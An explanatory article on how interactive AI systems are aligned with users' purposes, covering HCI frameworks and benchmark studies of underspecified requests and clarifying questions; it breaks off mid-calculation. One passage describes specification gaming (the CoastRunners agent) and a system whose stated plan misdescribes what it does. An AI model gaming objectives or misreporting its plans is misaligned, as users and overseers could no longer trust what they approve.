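# How interactive AI systems are kept aligned with their users' purposes: specification, process and evaluation

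## What does it mean for an interactive AI system to stay aligned with a user's purpose?

Interactive alignment is the process by which a person and an AI system agree, during use, on what the system should produce, how it should produce it and whether the result is what the person wanted. The idea belongs to human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. It is narrower than AI alignment in general, which covers every way of getting AI systems to bring about intended outcomes without harmful side effects. Researchers mostly pursue general alignment through the way they build and train a system, whereas interactive alignment happens later, when someone uses the finished system.

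Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how text continues and can therefore answer questions, write prose and write code. The user steers it with a prompt, which is a request, usually typed, sometimes with files or images attached. Developers make a raw model more responsive to prompts by training it on human feedback. People write or rate sample answers, and the training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that plans and takes actions with tools on a user's behalf, such as browsing, editing files or buying things. Like a chatbot, an agent can misread a request, but it can then also damage the user's files or spend their money on the wrong thing.

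### From picking operations to describing outcomes

A conventional program performs the operation the user picks, whereas a generative system works out the operations from a description of the outcome the user wants. In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (2023) called the generative style "intent-based outcome specification" and contrasted it with two earlier styles. In batch processing, from about 1945, users submitted a complete workflow on punched cards and often collected the printout the next morning; one mistake in the cards could ruin the whole run. In command-based interaction, from about 1964, users gave one command, checked the result, and then gave the next. Nielsen classes text terminals, Windows and smartphones as command-based.

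His example of the third style is a request for a pulp science-fiction cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet with two red moons. A Photoshop user in 2021 would have issued hundreds of commands to make that picture. Bing Image Creator returned four candidates in a few seconds.

The hundreds of commands were tedious, but each one gave the user a chance to check the result. Nielsen points out that command users don't need a settled goal at the start, because they can adjust as they see each result. Someone who describes an outcome can't check anything until the picture is finished. Nielsen disliked the space suits in his picture and found that the tools of the time gave him little help in fixing them. He also noted that people have a harder time correcting something when they don't know how the system made it. He doubted that "interaction" was even the right word, since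 he saw no turn-taking. That is an overstatement, because a chatbot does take turns, though a single turn can now contain hundreds of decisions that the user never sees. Nielsen bases his argument on long experience and offers no measurements, and he expected hybrid interfaces that keep plenty of buttons and menus.

### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

HCI already had a vocabulary for the gap between what a person wants and what a machine offers. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, began by observing that people's goals are psychological while a machine's controls and states are physical, so somebody has to translate between them. One of his everyday examples is a bath with separate hot and cold taps. The bather cares about temperature and total flow, but the taps control the hot flow *h* and the cold flow *c*. Total flow is *h* + *c* and temperature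 depends on the ratio of *h* to *c*, so making the water hotter at the same flow means turning both taps at once, in opposite directions. With two spouts, it is also hard to feel whether the mixture is right.

Norman called the distance from a user's goals to the machine the Gulf of Execution. The user crosses it by forming an intention, working out a sequence of actions and carrying them out. The distance back is the Gulf of Evaluation, which the user crosses by perceiving the machine's state, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal. These six steps and setting the goal make seven stages, though Norman warned that in real activity people skip some, repeat others and take them out of order. A designer can narrow either gulf by changing the machine, as plumbers did with the single-lever tap, and a user can narrow it by learning.

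He described someone who thinks a printed letter looks wrong. The writer has to turn "improve the appearance of the letter" into "change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs", then into "replace every .pp in the source file with .sp", and then into keystrokes in an editor. The writer must then format and print the file again to see whether the change worked. With a language model, the writer can type the first of those intentions without working out the rest.

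For some tasks, prompting nearly closes the Gulf of Execution. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) described the general approach of giving people a higher-level language, close to the way they think about the task, and having the machine translate it into lower-level instructions. At the time, such languages lacked generality, because one that fitted one kind of task closely fitted others badly or not at all. Prompts appear to avoid this limitation, since people can ask for almost anything in ordinary words. However, several different results usually fit the same words, and the system has to choose one.

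Hutchins and colleagues also described two ways to think of an interface. One is as a world of objects that the user acts on, such as a page of text in a screen editor. The other is as a conversation with an intermediary about objects the user cannot touch. They favoured the first for many purposes, but granted that descriptions are powerful. Prompting returns to the conversational interface, with a far more capable intermediary than any available in 1985.

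Norman warned that a "powerful", "intelligent" system can make the user a passive observer who no longer controls which operations take place or how. He was just as worried about weak systems, which leave so much translating to the user that the user again feels out of control. His gulfs of execution and evaluation describe the problem with weak systems well but are less helpful for powerful ones, where the hard part is what happens between the request and the result.

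### Three things to agree on

*AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) bases its framework on a three-step cycle: the user gives input, the system processes it, and the user assesses the output against a goal. The cycle applies to both spreadsheets and language models, but each step is different with AI. The user describes an outcome instead of naming an operation, the system determines the operations, and the output may be too long or too difficult for the user to judge unaided. Each change can create a mismatch between user and system, and the framework sets a design objective for each.

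*Specification alignment* is agreement on what outcome the user wants. The user states a goal, or the system infers one, as a coding assistant does from the surrounding file. The user then confirms that the system has interpreted the goal correctly, and they refine it until the match is good enough. A specification includes both the outcome and any constraints on it, such as code that a beginner can follow. Terry and colleagues distinguish interpreting a request from carrying it out well. An image generator that omits details the user asked for has poor specification alignment, even if the scene is photorealistic. If it includes every detail but renders them badly, it has interpreted the request correctly and the problem is a different one. Even a system with one fixed task, such as grading prostate cancer, can benefit from reminding users which problem it does not solve.

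*Process alignment* is agreement on how the system will produce the outcome, with some ability for the user to see the process and change it. One part of this, means alignment in the paper's terms, concerns whether the means are acceptable: safe, affordable, ethical, or compatible with the user's wish to feel that the work is still their own. Control alignment concerns whether the user has workable controls over particular steps. For example, PromptPaint, a research tool for making images, lets the user apply one prompt to the first third of the generation and another to the rest.

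*Evaluation alignment* helps the user judge the output. The 2023 text calls it "evaluation support" because this step does not align the system's actions, and the 2024 revision changed the name to "evaluation alignment". Verification support helps the user check that the output meets the goal. Comprehension support helps the user understand the output, which is a much stronger requirement. When the Go program AlphaGo played its Move 37, expert players could see the whole output at a glance but at first thought it was a mistake. They needed detailed analysis to recognise that the move was excellent.

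Norman's two gulfs, execution and evaluation, still apply when the user states a request and later judges the output. For the step in between, Terry and colleagues extend Norman's account with the Process Gulf, the gap between how a person would do the job and how the system does it. To control the process, the user has to find out what the system is doing and make sense of it (evaluation), then express a change in terms of operations the system actually has (execution).

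The paper's example is the diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, which starts with random visual noise and turns it into a picture step by step. Illustrators don't work this way, so an instruction such as "sketch the cowboy first, then add the moons" would not correspond to any step in the process. Users seldom need the lowest level of detail, and a designer can sometimes give them a simplified, editable stand-in for the real process, which Terry and colleagues call a surrogate process.

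### One request through all three stages

Their running example is a user who tells a code-writing system, "Write a TODO app." Each of the three agreements can fail on this request while the other two hold.

The first issue is specification, since the user's four words leave out the platform, the features and the look. Suppose she wants a list on her phone that the rest of the household can tick off, and the system writes a page for a desktop browser with a single private list. The code may be flawless and still not be what she wanted. A system designed for specification alignment would first have told her that it was going to write a basic app in JavaScript and HTML, with the ability to add and delete items, and given her the chance to object. She would probably notice the problem with "HTML" if she knew what it meant, but she might well miss that the reply didn't mention sharing, since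 an omission is harder to spot than an error.

Even if the features are exactly right, the system may have reproduced somebody else's code from its training data without attribution, or used a library that her employer forbids. This is a failure of process, and she couldn't detect it by using the finished app. She needed to be able to see and change the libraries and coding style the system would use, or to set a rule about attribution at the start.

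In the last case, the system understands the request and uses acceptable means but makes a mistake, and the list disappears whenever she closes the browser. Her evaluation fails to catch this because she cannot read the few hundred lines of code and tests only adding and deleting an item. Both work, so she accepts the app. The system could have run the code in a sandbox (an isolated environment where errors do no damage) and shown her the result, commented the code, summarised it in plain language or drawn a diagram of its parts. Running the code would help her verify that it works, while comments would help her understand it, which matters more if she plans to change the app later. Neither would prove the code correct, since no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct.

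The boundaries are less firm than these three cases suggest. The paper treats a rule about attribution as means alignment, but a user could just as reasonably call "contains no unattributed code" a property of the outcome she wants. One mechanism can also serve several objectives. A spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues turns its generated code into numbered plain-language steps that the user can edit, and Terry and colleagues list those steps under all three objectives. The distinction is most useful to a designer as a set of questions about whether the system could have misunderstood, whether it could have done the job in a way the user would reject, and whether the user would know.

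### Before, during or after the action

Terry and colleagues argue that the user and the system don't have to agree on what the user wants before the system acts. The system can present its interpretation before it acts, while it acts or after it has finished, and acting first is often more efficient. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, suggests code as the programmer types, and the programmer ignores any suggestion that is wrong. If it asked for a detailed specification before each line, it would be too tedious to use.

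Agreement on process can also come late, and sometimes it has to. For example, an image generator might report which sources in its training data most influenced a picture. A user might want to draw on some of those sources and avoid others, for copyright or credit reasons, but be unable to know which until the first picture exists.

They make an exception for actions that are costly, that bear on safety or that the user cannot undo, where the user should be able to check the plan before the system proceeds. Their reasoning amounts to comparing expected losses, though they don't put it in these terms. Checking first takes a little of the user's attention on every request. The expected loss from acting first is the probability of a misreading multiplied by the effort or money needed to correct it. A code suggestion can be corrected with a keystroke, so even frequent misreadings are tolerable.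 A mistaken non-refundable ticket costs the user its full price, and a deleted file with no backup may be impossible to recover. The same TODO app may or may not need a check first, depending on whether the system writes it to an empty folder or installs it over a live website.

For agents, a specification has to include permissions. Nielsen's later essay *Intent by Discovery* gives the example of "Plan my Chicago trip", a request that stays underspecified until it is clear what the budget is, which meetings cannot move, and whether the system may buy tickets or only prepare options. Long waits for results also strengthen the case for agreeing on the specification early. Norman complained about a refrigerator that took 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, by which time its owner had forgotten what the adjustment was. A user who returns after an agent has worked for several hours is in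 much the same position, with many more adjustments to remember.

The paper calls for "appropriate levels of alignment" but does not define how much agreement is enough, leaving designers to decide.

### What the framework leaves out

Terry and colleagues' framework is conceptual, and they ran no experiment. They applied their vocabulary to two image tools (Midjourney and PromptPaint) and two code tools (Copilot and Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet tool), noting which mechanisms each provides and which it lacks. For example, neither image tool had anything specifically to help users evaluate a picture, so they suggested linking the words of a prompt to regions of the image so that users could check that everything was there. These case studies show reasonably well that the vocabulary can describe systems and prompt ideas. They give much less support to the claim that such mechanisms improve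 the user's experience. Their only user evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' own study, whose participants found the tool's plain-language steps useful for understanding and debugging the code.

The paper also assumes one user and one system. It suggests that the same three objectives will apply when several people share a system, with the added task of getting everyone to agree, but leaves that to future research.

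More consequentially, Terry and colleagues exclude deceptive AI and specification gaming, which they call critical but outside their scope. In specification gaming, a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. The standard example is an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. The exclusion matters because when a user approves a system's stated plan, both the approval and the three-part scheme assume that the plan accurately describes what the system will do. If it doesn't, a better interface for approving plans will not help, because the user has not approved what the system actually does.

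### Intentions, values and other people

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, explains why the user's purpose, the standard used so far, cannot be the only one. He distinguishes six things a system might align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want), informed preferences (what they would want if rational and well informed), objective interests, and values (what the system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society).

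Interactive alignment mainly tries to close the gap between what users instruct and what they intend. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he instructed, but not what he intended. Gabriel thinks researchers are entirely right to devote substantial attention to this gap, but he argues that closing it would not be enough, because intentions can rest on false beliefs, be reckless, or aim to hurt someone. A fast system will also encounter situations about which its user has formed no intention.

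The other candidates also have problems. Behaviour is a poor guide to what is good for people, because they have addictions, hold preferences about how others should live, and learn to want less when they have had little. Preferences based on good information can still include a wish to do harm. A person's objective interests are a more reliable standard, but someone may have an interest in stealing without being entitled to steal. Gabriel favours principles that combine these elements, so that the user directs the system within limits that protect other people. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else.

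Suppose a user asks for an app that looks like a TODO list but secretly forwards a partner's messages. The system could understand the request perfectly, use only methods the user approves, and supply tests showing that the app does what the user wanted. It would still be aligned under the framework. Means alignment includes ethics, but only as something the user may care about, and this user doesn't.

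Like HCI, alignment research in general has tended to concentrate on a single human operator, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes. The paper treats the ability to follow instructions and intentions as a possible stepping stone, and holds that the choice of values has an unavoidable social and political side, because otherwise some people impose their values on the rest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether an assistant should serve only its user, or whether developers should find ways to take account of other people's preferences, goals and well-being too. A clearer prompt or a better preview of the plan cannot answer that question, because the other people affected are usually not using the assistant.

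## Why do requests fail to convey what people want?

Even an assistant that only has to consider its user usually has only the user's request to work from, and requests seldom contain everything that matters. A request is underspecified when it leaves out requirements that matter to the person, so that several results fit the words. "Write a TODO app" is underspecified for someone who wants a list the whole household can share, but adequate for a programmer who needs any small app to test a new computer. The wording alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because the difference depends on which results the person would reject.

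People leave things out for at least three reasons. Some don't yet know what they want and will find out when they see a result. Others know what they want but not what the system can do, so they ask for too little or for the wrong thing. Others know both but can't find words that produce the result, perhaps because the field has a technical term they have never met. These problems need different remedies, since neither a list of the system's features nor a glossary will help someone who hasn't decided what they want.

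*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the problem, examined how people without AI expertise write prompts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that users consistently struggle with prompts, give too little detail and get unsatisfactory output. Professional developers also leave things out of their prompts, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

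### The gulf of envisioning

Norman's account of using a machine includes a stage in which the user forms an intention. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) argues that most HCI research took this stage for granted. That did little harm with conventional software. A word processor has a fixed set of functions, and its designers can arrange the menus around what writers usually try to do. A chat box accepts any request, so before typing, the user has to picture the result and work out what information the model needs to produce it. The "gulf of envisioning" is the paper's term for the distance between a person's first intentions and a prompt that would get a good result.

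In their main example, someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably get something generic. A better prompt would specify that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and that the speech should last about five minutes and be warm, with a joke and a word about golf. The user already knew all of this but hadn't realized the model needed it.

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps. The *capability gap* is the difficulty of working out how the task should be done, in a form the model can act on. Cutting a two-page text to one page, for example, requires many choices about what to keep. Someone doing the job makes those choices along the way, but someone delegating it has to anticipate them or leave them to the model. Anticipating them is hard because much practical knowledge comes to mind only during the task. People explaining how to make a peanut butter and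 jelly sandwich tend to leave out steps they would never skip while making one.

The *instruction gap* is about wording. A user who wants a lively toast could write "make it funny", "act as an event emcee" or "punchy", but can't easily predict how each will change the text.

The *intentionality gap* appears when the output arrives. A user who typed only the goal never planned the toast, so they have no version of their own to compare with the model's. They can read every word and still not know whether the model could do better, or how. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this lack of a standard from Norman's Gulf of Evaluation, where the user has trouble reading the system's state.

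These gaps only roughly match the three reasons people leave things out of requests. The intentionality gap arises when people haven't worked out what they want, and the instruction gap arises when they can't put it into words. But the capability gap covers both not knowing the system and not knowing one's own methods.

Subramonyam and colleagues accept that users can look at the first draft and try again, but think this has more drawbacks than it seems to. Each draft takes time to read, and psychologists have found that people fixate on the first solution they see, so later versions may stay close to a mediocre first one. People with the vaguest intentions are probably the most susceptible. But planning a prompt in detail also takes work, and a generic draft may be good enough for a routine speech. Their argument, which draws on cognitive research into writing and problem-solving, makes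 the three gaps plausible, but they don't estimate how often each one spoils a result.

### What people leave out of a first request

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected some direct evidence of what requests leave out. They studied deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, spent two weeks asking an agent named DR Tulu questions from their own work. If a report didn't match what they expected, they rewrote and resubmitted the question until they were satisfied.

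This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question added information. The researchers had first left out scope, such as a period, place or population, in 45% of those 176, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as a comparison they wanted, in 33%. In about a fifth of the pairs, they had left out more than one of these.

A missing technical term looks like a problem of wording, but missing scope is harder to interpret. A researcher who adds "in children" after reading a report about adults may have meant children from the start or may have realised only then that age mattered, and the logs don't show which. The logs also come from three people in technical fields, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the general public leaves out the same things.

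To measure how missing information affects report quality, Wen and colleagues took complete questions from three existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and had a language model remove the scope, blur the terminology or delete the preferences. Three agents (DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools) wrote reports for both the complete and the reduced versions, and all reports were judged against the complete question. Removing the scope or blurring the terminology usually lowered the score significantly, while deleting the preferences had less effect. Making all three changes at once lowered scores by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. This combined test is severe, because most of the real first questions lacked only one kind of information.

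One question concerned a drug for bleeding after tonsil removal. When the question didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu's report drifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. However, Wen and colleagues found no significant change in how often the reports' cited documents backed their claims. Checking the citations would therefore not show readers that a report had answered a question they didn't ask.

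Some of the loss was unavoidable. When "a fungus" replaces the name of a particular species, no agent can recover the name by searching harder. It can only ask, cover several possibilities, or pick one and tell the user. Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' behaviour into *Ask*, where the agent asked the user a question instead of answering; *Assume*, where it acknowledged the ambiguity and proceeded on a stated assumption; and *Unaware*, where it answered as if nothing were missing.

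Unaware answers were the most common overall. On the most reduced questions from ResearchQA, one of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 was unaware in 74% of runs, DR Tulu in 87% and Tongyi in 93%. GPT-5.4 asked in 18% of those runs, and the other two almost never did. An unaware answer isn't always bad. When the rewriting turned "sodium hydroxide" into "a base" and "zeolite" into "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu still discussed the right substances, and its score went up.

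Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of the four conditions, answers in the Assume category lost more than those in the Unaware category. Wen and colleagues point out that the agents may have noticed the ambiguity mainly where it was worst, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions harms an answer. The scoring also didn't count the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can see it and object.

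### When the details arrive later

In a chat, users can supply a missing detail in the next message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models use details that arrive this way. It splits complete instructions into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each of the others adds a detail. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. A model that has been given the 20 and the 60 but not the melting will probably answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

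Laban and colleagues used 600 instructions from six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, doing arithmetic, captioning tables, and summarizing long document sets. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. A conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

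In the headline result, average performance fell from about 90% with the complete instruction to 65% when it was given in pieces. The 90% figure is more representative of the stronger models on tasks with a right answer than of the whole experiment. GPT-4.1, one of the best models tested, scored only 55 on captions and 27 on summaries even with complete instructions. Averaged over all models and tasks, the relative loss was 39%. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell by half, from 93 to 46.

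Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. Scores stayed at 95% of the original level, so the rewording had done little damage, although three of the weaker models lost between 8% and 14%. Once a prompt contains everything, its exact phrasing therefore seems to contribute much less to the instruction gap than Subramonyam and colleagues suggest, at least for the stronger models and for tasks with a checkable answer.

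The ten repetitions made it possible to separate lower ability from lower reliability. For the ten scores *S* that a model gets on one instruction, Laban and colleagues define

- aptitude: *A* = the 90th percentile of *S*
- unreliability: *U* = the 90th percentile of *S* − the 10th percentile of *S*

A model that scored 60 every time would have an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. A model that scored 95 in half its runs and 25 in the other half would have the same average, but an aptitude of 95 and an unreliability of 70. When models received instructions in pieces instead of all at once, they behaved much more like the second model. Aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%, and the best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart. So the models could often still do the task, but whether they did it in a given conversation depended largely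 on chance.

The transcripts suggest why. Models tended to offer a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that solution even when later details contradicted it. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Long replies worsened the results, apparently because the models confused their own guesses with the user's requirements. The two reasoning models, which generate extra text to work through a problem before answering, did no better than the rest.

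Repeating all of the user's earlier messages at each turn recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 65, compared with 93 for complete instructions. When a conversation has gone wrong, the user would therefore probably do better to start a new chat with all the requirements in one message than to keep correcting the old one.

Few people reveal what they want in such small pieces, and Laban and colleagues concede that the procedure can look adversarial. In response, they ran a smaller test on 31 instructions, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable even when an instruction was split into only two pieces. In other ways the procedure was easier on the models than real conversations often are, since the simulated user always supplied every detail eventually and never changed the subject.

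The age of the models is a more serious limit. Laban and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and o3; Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro; three of Meta's Llama models; and OLMo-2, Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Command-A. All predate the second half of 2025, so the percentages may understate how well current models perform.

### The same task from different people

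An agent can also fail on a requirement that the user did state. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate such failures from cases where the user left the requirement out, using much newer models. It tested computer-use agents, which operate a web browser by opening pages, clicking and typing. Of the 74 tasks, 38 asked for information from live websites, and 36 asked for an action, such as ordering food or booking a stay, on working copies of real sites where mistakes had no real consequences.

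A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played the users. It had 44 personas, four for each of 11 domains such as travel, food and health: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a "practical" user with a deadline. Each persona had a profile of 37 attributes, including age, income and patience. Playing a persona, the model received the benchmark's original instruction as a private checklist, wrote a request in its own words and answered up to five questions from the agent. The agent saw only the conversation.

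Nine models served as the agent: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, Muse Glimmer 30B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 27B, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3. Each model attempted every task five times, once with the original instruction and once for each of the four personas in the task's domain. That makes 370 runs per model and 3,330 in total.

Task completion is the share of the original requirements that the agent met, except on action tasks, where a program checked the final state of the site and gave full marks or none. Mean completion fell from 0.689 with the original instruction to 0.441 with the personas' requests, a drop of 36%. Each model's score fell by between 28% and 45%. Completion was highest with the experts' requests, at 0.504, and lowest with the older adults', at 0.402.

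To find out where the losses came from, Li and colleagues labelled each requirement by whether it was raised, engaged and met. A requirement was *raised* if the user stated it, clearly implied it or confirmed it when asked, *engaged* if the agent did anything about it, right or wrong, and *met* if the result satisfied it. Suppose the original task is to book a restaurant in a particular neighbourhood. If the user never mentions the neighbourhood, the requirement is not raised. If the user mentions it but the agent searches the whole city, it is raised but not engaged. If the user mentions it and the agent searches by neighbourhood but books a place just outside it, the requirement is raised and engaged but not met.

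Li and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of the 1,230 cases in which a persona's request scored lower than the original instruction on the same task with the same model.

| Main cause of the lower score | Share of the 1,230 cases |
|---|---|
| The agent engaged with what the user raised and still got a requirement wrong | 59.9% |
| The only requirements missed were ones the user never raised | 17.1% |
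| The user asked the agent to stop before the final step, and it did | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the final step on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent never engaged with a requirement the user raised | 2.1% |

On these figures, omission explains a minority of the failures, accounting for 23% of the older adults' losing cases and 6% of the experts'. The 59.9% is a share of cases, so a case that lost a tenth of a point counts as much as one that lost everything. An agent also gets the label "engaged" whether it misread a requirement and acted on the misreading or understood it and failed to carry it out. Li and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is carrying the user's words through a long series of actions. That may be right, but the labels can't rule out misunderstanding.

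The labels are also less certain than the decimals suggest. Another copy of GPT-5.6-terra assigned them, and two human annotators checked a subset. The annotators agreed with the model fairly well on whether a requirement was met, but agreement on "raised" and "engaged" was only slight to moderate after allowing for chance. Those two labels determine whether a case counts as an omission or as a failure on something the user said.

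The 11.2% in the table weren't failures from the user's point of view. One older adult wanted to hire a freelancer but asked to confirm a fixed price before any offer went out. The agent, running on MiniMax M3, prepared the offer and stopped. The user rated it 5 out of 5, but the checker gave it zero because the site showed no offer. Requests like this were especially common among experts, who often wanted to review a draft before the agent sent anything. In another case, an older adult asked for a nearby gym instead of the three businesses named in the original task. The agent found one and the user was satisfied, but the checker again gave it zero.

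The fall from 0.689 to 0.441 reflects both worse performance by the agents and slight differences in what users wanted, so it overstates how badly the agents served them. Scores could also overstate how well agents served users. Among persona requests that the agents completed in full, users gave the top rating in only 62.7% of cases, compared with 84.1% for the original instructions. One user asked for a simple dinner from a supermarket's two-for-one offers and got a list of alternative meats, which met three of the four requirements but which the user rated 2 out of 5.

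The agents rarely asked users about the unstated requirements, though asking should have recovered some of them. Of their 609 questions, 24% were about something the user had omitted, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. Completion on the personas' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance. On action tasks with the original, complete instruction, it fell from 0.583 to 0.472. In the five runs that went from pass to fail, the simulated user had answered with a constraint that was not in the task, such as the wrong year, and the agent had followed it. Showing Astra the user's profile didn't recover the loss either.

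This is reasonable evidence that always asking a question does little good if the questions are poorly chosen. It is weak evidence about questions in general, because 78% of the simulated users' answers in the main experiment added details that weren't in the task. Experiments with better questions, or with people answering them, could give different results.

### What simulated users can show about real ones

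Simulation allows comparisons that would be very hard to make with people. No human participant can make the same request ten times without remembering the previous attempts, and recruiting people for 200,000 conversations would be very expensive. With a simulated user, researchers can also hold the task fixed and vary only the phrasing or the timing. Such experiments provide good evidence about how models react to a certain kind of input. Laban and colleagues present their simulation only as a way to study model behaviour, and say that its conversations are not representative of the ones people have with AI.

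The simulations are weaker evidence of how often real people produce that kind of input. Li and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools to help customers, with 451 people. The simulated customers had been wordier and more polite than the people, and their first messages had been more complete. If that holds generally, tests with simulated users underestimate how much people leave out. But the personas in PersonaCUABench were explicitly allowed to leave things unsaid and tended to invent constraints, which could lead to an overestimate instead. These data don't show which effect is larger.

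Simulated users' satisfaction scores are also doubtful. When two human annotators rated a subset of the PersonaCUABench results, they matched the persona's score exactly in only about 37% of cases, though they came within one point in nearly 80%. Differences between groups of users call for even more caution. A language model's impression of a 70-year-old on a modest income may draw heavily on stereotypes, and Li and colleagues warn against applying their group results to real populations.

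Wen and colleagues stayed closer to real behaviour by basing their reduced questions on what real researchers had left out. When they asked GPT-4o to tell the generated questions from the human ones, it did only slightly better than chance, at 58% and 54% in two attempts, though a human judge might have noticed more.

All three experiments share a limitation that better imitation wouldn't remove. Each incomplete request had a complete version, which the simulated user held as a checklist or a set of pieces, or which the graders used as the standard. The experiments can therefore measure what happens when users know what they want but don't fully convey it, but not what happens when they don't yet know. Someone planning a holiday may discover that they hate early flights only when an agent proposes one, in which case there was no hidden requirement for the agent to find when they typed the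 request.

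## Does it help if the system asks questions before it acts?

Asking questions before the work starts lets users add what they left out, and sometimes makes them decide something they hadn't thought about. In most experiments, good questions recover part of the quality lost to an incomplete request. However, systems often don't ask when they should, and many of the questions they do ask don't address what matters. An experiment with 180 people suggests that users check the system's answer less carefully after answering questions about what they want.

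### How people make sure they have understood each other

People often ask such questions in conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) discusses a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and he says "yeah" before she answers no. Alan had spoken the words of a question, but he hadn't succeeded in asking it until he confirmed what she had heard.

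Clark and Brennan divide a contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which the speaker offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it. Grounding is the process by which both people try to reach the belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". That criterion varies with the purpose. For example, a caller asking for a phone number needs a more exact understanding than two people gossiping.

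People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh", steady attention or a reply that fits, rather than simply taking silence as understanding. A reply that doesn't fit exposes the misunderstanding, as when Groucho Marx says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones and Chico asks where to meet him.

An AI system often responds to a request with the finished product. If that product is a ten-page report, the user may have to read much of it to find out how the system understood the request, and by then the system has done the work. A short question from the system gives similar evidence earlier and with less effort.

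Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to minimise their combined effort, not just the speaker's. Someone may begin with a rough description and let the listener help to complete it, because a perfect description would take more effort in total. On this view, "Write a toast for Taylor" is a reasonable opening, and it fails mainly when the listener doesn't help to complete it. Asking too many questions also goes against the principle, since each one adds turns. The theory explains why a system might ask questions, but it doesn't establish how often a system should ask, and it describes people, who share a great deal of background and can often see each other's faces.

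### When a question is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treated the choice between acting and asking as a problem in decision theory. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the system can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment.

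Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal in question, and let *u* be the value of each outcome. The expected value of each option is:

- acting: *p* × *u*(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, no goal)
- asking: *p* × *u*(ask, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(ask, no goal)
- doing nothing: *p* × *u*(nothing, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(nothing, no goal)

The system picks the option with the highest expected value. If the user has the goal, acting is usually better than asking, but if the user doesn't, an unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action. This typically produces two thresholds for *p*, the probability that the user has the goal. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

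The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut would need more confidence before acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, so the threshold is lower. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. Horvitz also recommended that an uncertain system do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week.

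A person who has typed a request clearly wants something, so the choice is usually between asking and acting on the likeliest interpretation. As an illustration with invented numbers, let *p* be the probability that this interpretation is right. A right action is worth 1, a wrong one −3, and asking and then acting correctly 0.8, because the question costs the user some time. The expected value of acting at once is

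*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3) = 4*p* − 3.

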